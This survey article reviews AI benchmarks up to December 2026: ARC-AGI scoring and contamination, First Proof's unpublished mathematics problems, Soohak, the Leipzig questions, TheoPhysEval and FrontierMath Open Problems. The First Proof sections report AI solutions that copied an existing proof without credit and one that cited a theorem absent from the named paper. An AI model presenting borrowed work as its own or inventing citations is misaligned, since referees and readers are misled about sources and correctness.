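In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64)/21, or about 41%. The first term in the formula limits its score to 10/21, or about 48%, however few actions it takes on those four levels. The overall RHAE is the average across all games.

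The printed formula for a level's score appears to contain an error, because it allows a score of 1.15², or 132%, while the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, applies the limit after squaring, as $\min(1.15,(h/a)^2)$, which matches the text. The two versions differ only when a system needs at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

RHAE counts a system's experience during the test but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet's definition includes both. A high RHAE could therefore come from fast learning or from earlier practice on similar games.

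Some of the score may also reflect how well a system can read the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* says the games should test reasoning rather than perception, and notes that a model that had failed one game solved it through the same interface once it had a hand-crafted strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception, not planning, governs performance.

### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

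AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. The main advance that year was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while it is taking the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before they answer, then also made progress on the puzzles.

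Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the best contest score in 2025 at 24%, at a computing cost of \$0.20 per puzzle. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not have looked up the answers.

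Scores rose even more steeply on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores for March and July. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the December score.

| Date (2026) | Leading model | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% |
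| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The September and December scores come from ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with different software that also preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

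Contest entrants have much less computing power than the companies behind these models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the \$700,000 grand prize.

### Whether the tasks stay new

A private puzzle that is absent from a model's training data may still closely resemble puzzles in it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. A model writes puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. With enough repetition, this produces millions of puzzles, which may cover the possible rules so densely that the model barely needs to adapt to a private puzzle.

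The foundation believes this has already happened with leading models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain that numbers stood for colours, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on ARC data. But it could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles alone, so the test is weak evidence that Google trained it on large numbers of lookalikes. The test also doesn't show how much such training would have raised the model's score.

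Training on similar questions can raise scores on unseen ones, as it did for Olmo 3, and a private set offers little protection against this. It prevents a model from memorising the exact puzzles, but not from learning their format.

Contest entries are more informative because teams must publish their methods to receive prize money. NVIDIA's NVARC team won in 2025 by training a fairly small model on computer-generated puzzles and using test-time training, so its method openly included practice on puzzles similar to those in the test.

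Tiny models also show how much of the format a system can learn without general knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model trained from scratch on the puzzles' own examples in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which would explain why so little training was enough to reach 44%. In its 2025 paper awards, ARC Prize honoured a model with about 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

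However, practice on other puzzles cannot explain every success. Another winning paper presented CompressARC, which solved roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 by training on one puzzle at a time, without outside data.

The ARC-AGI-2 format has since become more learnable too. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

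### How the 2026 entrants played the games

The games leave more to learn during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available language model. In each game, its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of moves. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games.

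Some of its skill may still have come from preparation. One of the submissions Frieder selected for the ARC-AGI-3 track switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training, so it is hard to say how much of the score came from learning within each game.

Entrants also differed in how much of their own knowledge they built into their systems. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading entries as of June. The winner, Tufa Labs, has a language model write and run its own Python code. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model the game as an image. The runner-up, Reki, included a fixed preference for clicking on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Such a rule may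 well help in an unfamiliar game, but it was the developer who worked it out rather than the system.

The third-placed entrant reported that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. This is to be expected if the hidden games differ from the public ones, and it suggests that tuning a system to the public games has limited value.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measured whether practice on some ARC tasks helps with others. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of tasks and could use what it had stored from earlier ones. On a later test of tasks it had already seen, this stored experience cut the cost by 37% for ARC-AGI-2 and 13% for ARC-AGI-3. It saved nothing on unseen tasks from either benchmark. These are early results from one model, and they don't cover training a model's weights on millions of similar tasks, which could have a much larger effect.

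The foundation tries to keep systems prepared specially for the test off its official leaderboard by reporting only general-purpose models and leaving out all scores on the public games. But it can't inspect the training data of commercial models. A developer could generate thousands of similar games, train a model on them, and easily check the results because each game records when the player wins. Developers have had time to do this, since the foundation released the first preview games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra's result.

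It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games. Because the private games have different mechanics, practice would probably teach a way of exploring more than specific solutions. A model might learn to try each key, watch what changes and write down the rule. That method would help in many unfamiliar situations, but it would make the test less novel than it was for the models of March 2026.

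### Chollet's case and the main objection

Chollet's argument for the series rests partly on its record. Between 2019 and 2024, developers greatly improved language models by training them on more data, but the models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose when models began to reason at length during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* says that no other benchmark at the time showed this change so precisely, and that the latest language models without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. If so, the puzzles measured something that exam-style benchmarks had missed.

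The main objection is that any fixed format becomes learnable once it attracts enough effort. In December 2025 the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2. The headline of The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) sums up the objection. Faster progress on the later versions supports it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before the 2024 breakthroughs. The best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in about a year, and the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 81% in less than nine months.

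The foundation largely accepts this objection. It says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, which it calls a moving target, and it expects to replace each version of the test as AI improves. It now recommends that private tasks differ in kind from any public examples.

On this view, the most informative result is a model's score when a new version of the test first appears, before developers can prepare for it. Three months after Poetiq's result, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Success on the puzzles had not led to efficient play in the games. This score somewhat exaggerates the difference, because RHAE penalises wasted moves heavily. A model that completed every level using four times as many actions as a human would score only about 6%.

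By the same reasoning, the December scores show only that AI systems can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as people. The next version will need to test whether they can do the same in an unfamiliar format.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger's account of a puzzle-solving system without neural networks, describes the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation.

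In all three existing versions of ARC-AGI, the designers know the rule of each puzzle or the winning condition of each game, and people have already solved the tasks, so a solution can at most be new to the system. A test of invention would be harder to score because it would need some way to recognise a good idea that its designers had not thought of.

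## Research problems solved but not yet published

Mathematicians often solve a problem months before they publish the solution. During that time the problem has a known answer that no model can have found on the web, and it comes from research instead of from a test designer. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, builds its tests from such problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they wanted something new because contest questions don't reflect what researchers do, and because AI systems now search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they solved a problem or found its solution. The project released or tested ten problems at a time in February, June and October 2026.

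### One problem from start to finish

Problem 2 of the June batch came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band, but only if the strip is long enough for its width. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz proved that the length must be more than √3 times the width. The new problem divides the strip into triangles and allows each one to be distorted so that one edge gets shorter and the other two get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this because it covers only paper that keeps its lengths.

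For the problems in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors needed a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They agreed not to discuss the problem with any AI system outside controlled tests, and wrote a statement in advance about the proof's novelty and difficulty. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew the 2025 proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the 2025 one.

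In late April the contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They used a service that did not store conversations, so the problems could not end up in training data. Each attempt had a limit of 30 minutes. No model solved Problem 2 or any of the other nine problems in the final set. The organisers discarded two other candidates. A model had immediately reduced one to a published result, and an AI search had found a reference from which the other followed quickly. An expert checked each human proof.

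The organisers then ran four AI systems on their own cloud account. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. One of these was ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich.

Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A verdict of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass, and major revisions or rejection counted as a fail. A gap in a proof was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review.

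Three of the four solutions to Problem 2 passed with minor revisions. All three translated Schwartz's earlier proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's 2025 paper line by line in places and even kept its labels, but never cited it. The solution from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) cited older work on the subject but not Schwartz's paper, an omission that one referee, evidently Schwartz, found "pretty shocking". OpenAI's solution cited the paper, but not for the part that relied on it. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution, however, surprised the referees with a new example built from six triangles.

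The pretests were meant partly to exclude problems that a closely related published proof would answer. Problem 2 got through because the pretest models failed to make the translation in 30 minutes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which later succeeded, was not used in the pretests because it was not available with zero data retention. A problem can therefore pass a pretest even when a route from the literature exists, if the models tested don't find it.

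### From February to October

The three batches differed in more than their problems:

| Batch (2026) | Longest human proof | Who ran the AI systems | Formal grading | Most problems solved by one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 5 pages | Participants | None | Not graded |
| June | 8 pages | First Proof | One overall verdict | 6 of 10 |
| October | 12 pages | First Proof | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution | 9 of 10 |

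In February anyone could try the problems for a week before the organisers released the answers. Nobody could verify how much human help a system had received. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. The February results are therefore useful as examples but not as a success rate.

In June, the systems solved seven of the ten problems between them. The editors judged that ProofCouncil solved six, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five each, and Princeton's harness, which had technical faults, one. ProofCouncil might well have solved a seventh, but errors on OpenAI's servers left it without an answer to Problem 6.

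The time human authors had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6, on lattices, took its two authors four to five months in all, and both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness produced essentially flawless proofs. Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, and no system made substantial progress. Interviewed in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Williams, one of the organisers, offers the explanation that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in either subject or method.

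First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the October batch, which had five entrants. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine problems for \$1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for \$36. That is about \$5 per solved problem, compared with about \$210 for ProofCouncil. Of the other harnesses, MerLean solved four and Anthropic's Siege solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Every problem had at least one correct solution.

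Humanize, the fifth entrant, solved none of the problems. It was the first to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. First Proof (2026) reports that every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors, although the run cost about \$2,000. Reviewers generally found it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The rise from six solved problems to nine probably reflects real progress, since the page limit went up and the underlying OpenAI model improved. The amount of progress is uncertain because each batch has only ten problems and no problem appears in more than one batch.

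### Wrong answers, poor writing and missing credit

Some of the failures in June were hard to spot. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the result from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove. In a Harvard FAS article, Abouzaid says one of the main findings of the June batch was that AI solutions are hard to check.

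The October batch therefore introduced negative scoring, to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong answer. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as solved, and a missing answer scored zero. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a system has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected score from answering is

$$
p-(1-p)=2p-1
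$$

so it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and solved seven, so Siege's caution did not make the answers it gave more reliable than Astra's, at least in this small sample. The number of problems solved does not reflect the penalty at all, because a wrong answer and a missing one both count as unsolved.

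In June, a correct and comprehensible proof could not receive a verdict below minor revisions, however bad its citations were, so the uncredited translations of Schwartz's proof passed. The October round fixed this by grading attribution separately. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. So only six or seven of ProofCouncil's solutions were both correct and adequately cited, though nine count as solved.

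Exposition was weaker still. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for it, and *From Solvers to Research* reports only four with full marks. Poor exposition matters more for judging usefulness than capability, but it also makes it harder for referees to find an error or recognise a borrowed idea.

### What the referees found new

Referees of the June batch also commented on novelty and found arguments for Problems 3, 5 and 9 that differed from the human proofs.

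Problem 5 impressed them most. It concerns an equation for a randomly shaken string with fixed ends, which receives an infinitely sharp push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether the string can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The human authors thought this push too irregular for the classical methods and used newer ones. ProofCouncil found an estimate that controls the push, and then a classical argument was enough. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors did. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

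In Problem 3, each of several coins has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability $p$. The total weight of the heads is therefore $p$ on average. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which this total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$. ProofCouncil proved this for $p=1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p=2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. The result for $p=2/k$ appeared to be new. But ProofCouncil missed the main idea of the human solution, which links the problem to a decades-old conjecture and settles every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. Neither solution covers all values of $p$, so a pass on this problem meant a correct and worthwhile partial result.

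Problem 9 was to interpret certain numbers in algebra as counts of objects. Three systems found valid interpretations, all different from one another and from the human one. Since the problem allows many correct answers, these differences are weaker evidence of originality than in Problem 5. The referees preferred ProofCouncil's interpretation to the other AI answers and found it simpler but less natural than the human one.

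A proof that differs from the human authors' proof may still use an idea they already had. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid said that in one case an AI system carried out a strategy that the authors had identified but found too tedious to pursue. A similar proof also doesn't mean that the system copied the human one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's accepted solution to Problem 6 followed the same general strategy as the human proof, which was still unpublished.

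### How selection changes the score

First Proof leaves out many hard problems because it only includes problems for which someone has already found a short proof. Most of the February questions were lemmas, smaller steps in larger works whose main results the organisers considered beyond current systems. Scores on First Proof are therefore higher than they would be on research problems in general.

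Pretesting works in the opposite direction. Suppose that older models can solve a share $q$ of the candidate problems, and the organisers drop all of these. A newer model can solve every dropped problem and a share $r$ of the rest. It scores $r$ on the test, but on the full set of candidates it would have scored

$$
q+(1-q)r
$$

If $q$ is 40% and $r$ is 50%, the model scores 50% on the test and would have scored 70% without the filter. This effect may be modest for First Proof. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert puts the number of June candidates at around 20, and the organisers report dropping only two after the pretests, both because of existing literature. The two biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, so a First Proof score is not an estimate of the share of research problems that AI can solve.

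*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of newly commissioned mathematics questions, uses a much stricter filter. Contributors earned between \$36 and \$3,623 for each accepted question and had to write it without AI. The 340 questions in the Challenge set cover graduate-level and research-adjacent mathematics. Contributors could submit a question to this set through the main system only if several large open-weight models all failed it. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 30.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.4%, but these models are about a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

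The filter also keeps some questions that a model failed by chance and might solve on another attempt. Two of the models that had to fail a question for it to pass the filter, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-235B, later averaged 11.3% and 8.0% on the Challenge set. Some of their correct answers may have been to questions that the team bought in bulk from another platform, which may not have gone through the same filter.

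One contributor told Son and colleagues that in an earlier project in 2025, contributors could sometimes turn a single paper into a hard question. This worked less well as models got better at search, and contributors to the Challenge set increasingly had to combine ideas from several specialised papers. Writing one question often took a day or more.

Son and colleagues also tested models on 99 rejected questions that contained contradictions, lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%, while Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%. First Proof has no equivalent test, though its negative scoring rewards a related kind of caution.

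Human performance on Soohak depends heavily on the format. Five teams with 25 members in total together solved 50.6% of a sample of 79 questions. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, teams with olympiad experience did better than researchers with doctorates, probably because the 4.5-hour limit favoured quick competition methods. Newly written questions with short answers can therefore still reward contest skills more than research skills.

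### The limits of exercise-style questions

A workshop in Leipzig in May 2026 tested how long questions based on public research can stay difficult. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes 100 questions from 49 mathematicians. A typical question takes a published result and asks for a specific number or formula that the paper does not give. The rules barred solutions that relied on unpublished work, although many contributors would have preferred to ask about their current research. Five models attempted each question once, and the team rejected any question that more than three of them answered correctly.

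In May the best model solved 44 questions on a single attempt. By September the best score was 91, and there was only one question that no model had solved at any stage. Stump and colleagues conclude that this style of question has "reached its limits" for testing the best models, though it remains informative for other models.

The September models could search the web and run code, which the May models could not, so not all of the increase came from better mathematical ability. The questions, though not the answers, had also been online since June, before any of the September models came out. But the team had already reached 88 in early June by giving GPT-5.5 Pro, with search and code, three attempts at each question, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the later exposure.

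The Leipzig results also show how little a single pretest reveals. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions correctly in May, but given 20 attempts at each question, it solved 44 at least once. It solved 19 of those 44 no more than three times, so after a single attempt, each of the 19 would usually have been classed as beyond the model.

The October First Proof results suggest that using unpublished research instead of public papers helps only for a while. Although the problems came from current research and required full proofs, AI systems collectively solved all ten.

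### Fifty physics calculations without a difficulty filter

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. A specialist would typically need about a day or less to solve one in their own area. The researchers asked for hard problems but kept those that AI could solve, because they wanted the set to represent ordinary research calculations.

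Contributors usually created a problem by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. One such paper studied how information escapes from a model black hole in a five-dimensional spacetime. The new problem is to find when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing in a four-dimensional version. A solver has to find the right paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. When they could search the web, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without making the necessary changes.

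GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under \$3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 got 27 and 21. Each model had only one run. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it.

When Chandra and colleagues also ran the models without web access, Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems, even though many of the problems depend on formulas a person would have to look up. The team concludes that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. As far as anyone knows, the answers were new to the models, but much of the method was not. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the team cannot rule out that an answer had leaked.

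The test also exposed mistakes by the human experts. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Without this check, Astra's score would have been too low.

Other benchmarks have also contained errors. During the later Leipzig runs, contributors corrected four answers, and three of the corrected answers matched those GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Stump and colleagues cite a review of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, which found errors in 42% of 350 problems. Comparing a model's answers with the answer key reveals such errors only where the two disagree, so if the model makes the same mistake as the key, its answer is marked correct. First Proof's referees can catch such mistakes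 because they read the whole argument, but grading the October batch of ten problems took thirty experts two days.

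## Open problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no answer key, so its solution can't leak into training data, and a mistake in the key can't cause examiners to reject a correct answer. But examiners need another way to check solutions. First Proof relies on expert referees, which is slow. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses a custom program, called a verifier, to check solutions to each problem. UQ, a project led from Stanford University, has language models screen answers before people check them.

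### Checking a Hadamard matrix of order 668

One of Epoch's problems was to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and 668 columns. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Here is one of order 4, meaning that it has four rows and four columns:

$$
H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

To compare two rows, multiply the two entries in each column and add up the results. The second and third rows give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, which means that they agree in half of the columns. Every other pair also gives zero, and each row multiplied by itself gives 4. For a matrix $H$ of order $n$, these conditions amount to

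$$
HH^{T}=nI
$$

where $H^T$ is $H$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A single wrong entry breaks the pattern. If the last entry of the bottom row were −1, the first and last rows would give 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the grid would fail the check.

According to a conjecture from 1893, a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. From 2005 onwards, 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists several recipes for building these matrices. Sylvester's gives every order that is a power of two. Paley's two recipes need a suitable prime or prime power, which for order 668 would have to be 667 or 333, but 667 is 23 × 29 and 333 is 9 × 37. Trying every possible grid would mean checking $2^{446{,}224}$ of them.

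Checking a proposed Hadamard matrix of order 668 takes only 222,778 comparisons between rows. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one on X and announced matrices for all the other orders up to 2,000 for which none was known. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes checking the posted matrix on a phone with about 20 lines of Python.

This check settles whether the matrix is correct, regardless of how Alpöge's team found it. But the announcement did not explain their method. Nechita finds this the most convincing complaint about the announcement, because a giant matrix gives other mathematicians almost no ideas they could use elsewhere.

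### How Epoch AI chose the problems

Epoch AI had a pilot list of 14 problems online by January 2026 and expanded it to 50 on 31 July. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts. An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik then judges how much a solution would matter. Epoch uses four tiers of significance. The examples below come from *FrontierMath*, Epoch's launch post for the pilot.

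| Tier | What it means | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Construct graphs that establish a lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce results like this regularly | Construct certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
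| Major advance | A typical number theorist or graph theorist would want to understand the outline of the solution | Find a polynomial whose Galois group is M23 |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics | Find an algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one |

For the pilot, contributors estimated how many mathematicians had seriously tried each problem, and their answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. These times ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

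Some of the problems may be impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch roughly estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable as posed. On a list of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, so a system that solved 30 might have solved every solvable one.

Despite such doubts, Epoch included a problem that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The question is significant, and when Epoch chose it, mathematicians had no consensus on whether the conjecture was true.

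Epoch gives each leading model four attempts at every problem, with web search, code and up to a million output tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. It does not publish percentage scores. Epoch retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models can look up the solution.

### Problems that Epoch withdrew

A verifier can check a Hadamard matrix simply by applying the definition. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer, and no program can try them all. For these, the verifier runs the submitted algorithm on a selection of large integers for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

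Epoch AI tests each verifier on a solved variant of the open problem. *Inverse Galois*, which concerns the group M23, uses the smaller group M22 for this test. However, a correct solution to the open problem may take a form that the verifier's author did not foresee.

The change log on the benchmark's main page lists several failures of this kind. In June 2026 Epoch AI noted that its verifier for a problem about surfaces with many singular points could not yet handle one method of solving it. In July it withdrew that problem and the knot problem, which the launch post had used as its example of a breakthrough, because the verifiers for both would not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

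In September Epoch withdrew an algebra problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

Epoch withdrew two more problems, after AI had solved them, because they were not important enough. In March it decided that a solution to one would not be publishable in its own right. In July it judged that the other, about hypergraphs (a generalisation of networks), had never been notable enough.

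The hypergraph problem was the first on the list that AI solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. But the conjecture came from a 2019 paper, so it was too recent to meet the ten-year minimum that Epoch now sets for its lowest tier.

Epoch may well have been right about both problems. But one of the benchmark's main attractions is that mathematicians rate each problem before anyone knows how hard the solution will be. Removing the two problems after AI had solved them weakens that advantage, because a solved problem can easily look less interesting in hindsight. The removals also lower the count of AI successes. Since June, Epoch has not displayed failed AI attempts, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how rare a success is.

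### Dividing the credit between people and AI

M23 is a group, a mathematical description of symmetry. The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. For M23, the polynomial must have 23 roots and 10,200,960 such rearrangements. M23 was the last of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups without a known polynomial with rational coefficients.

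In *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found a polynomial with rational coefficients whose Galois group is M23. They began with a family of exactly seven geometric objects, each of which leads to polynomials with the right symmetries. The difficulty was that one would expect the seven objects to be algebraically tied together, in which case none of them would give rational coefficients.

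Huang and colleagues calculated the first object to 40 digits and identified the exact numbers the decimals represented. They found that six of the objects are related to one another, while the other is separate and gives rational coefficients. They then proved the result with exact computations, but they have no conceptual explanation for why the objects divide this way.

Claude and ChatGPT models searched the literature, wrote code, checked results and proofread. Huang and colleagues write that AI greatly sped up the computations, but that people made the key strategic decisions. Constructing the polynomials took 11 hours on one core of a desktop processor, so a lack of computing power does not explain why the problem had stayed open.

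On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. It counted a solution as AI's only if AI had "unambiguously" contributed the core ideas, and it relied heavily on what the people involved said. One author had said it would probably be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Another had said human collaborators made some of the most important decisions.

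The next day Epoch marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. Alpöge had credited three people and Claude, and Nechita quotes the announcement as saying that "humans have found" the matrix. Epoch called its decision provisional and said it would change the label if people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

These decisions are hard to reconcile. Uncertainty about who had the core ideas counted against AI in the M23 case, but Epoch credited AI in the Hadamard case even though nobody had publicly explained the ideas.

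On 16 September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve on its own. It had seen several cases in which people directed an AI system over many rounds and probably would not have succeeded without it. Epoch relabelled several problems and suggests counting them as AI solutions in any analysis that has to choose between human and AI. They counted as human solutions under the old policy, so the number of AI solutions can rise even if no more problems have been solved.

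Solutions now exist for problems from at least three of Epoch's four tiers. The hypergraph problem was in the lowest tier, and the M23 problem was in the "major advance" tier. In July 2026, David Turturean announced a proof, obtained mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, for a problem in the "solid result" tier, which is between those two.

### Who pays, and who can use the verifiers

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds the benchmark. Epoch also sells access to the verifiers to help pay the mathematicians who write them. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. It also funded the original FrontierMath, but Epoch developed Open Problems independently and is its sole owner.

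Under the terms in the launch post, a buyer must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor whenever a verifier accepts a solution. The post doesn't mention any duty to report failures, so a buyer could test thousands of attempts and disclose only the one that worked. This advantage matters most for problems with complicated verifiers, because anyone can write a simple one, such as the check for a Hadamard matrix.

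### Unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

Verifiers only work for questions whose answers a program can check. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *UQ*. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Rules about age, views and votes cut these to 33,916. Language models then judged whether each question was clear, difficult and answerable, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

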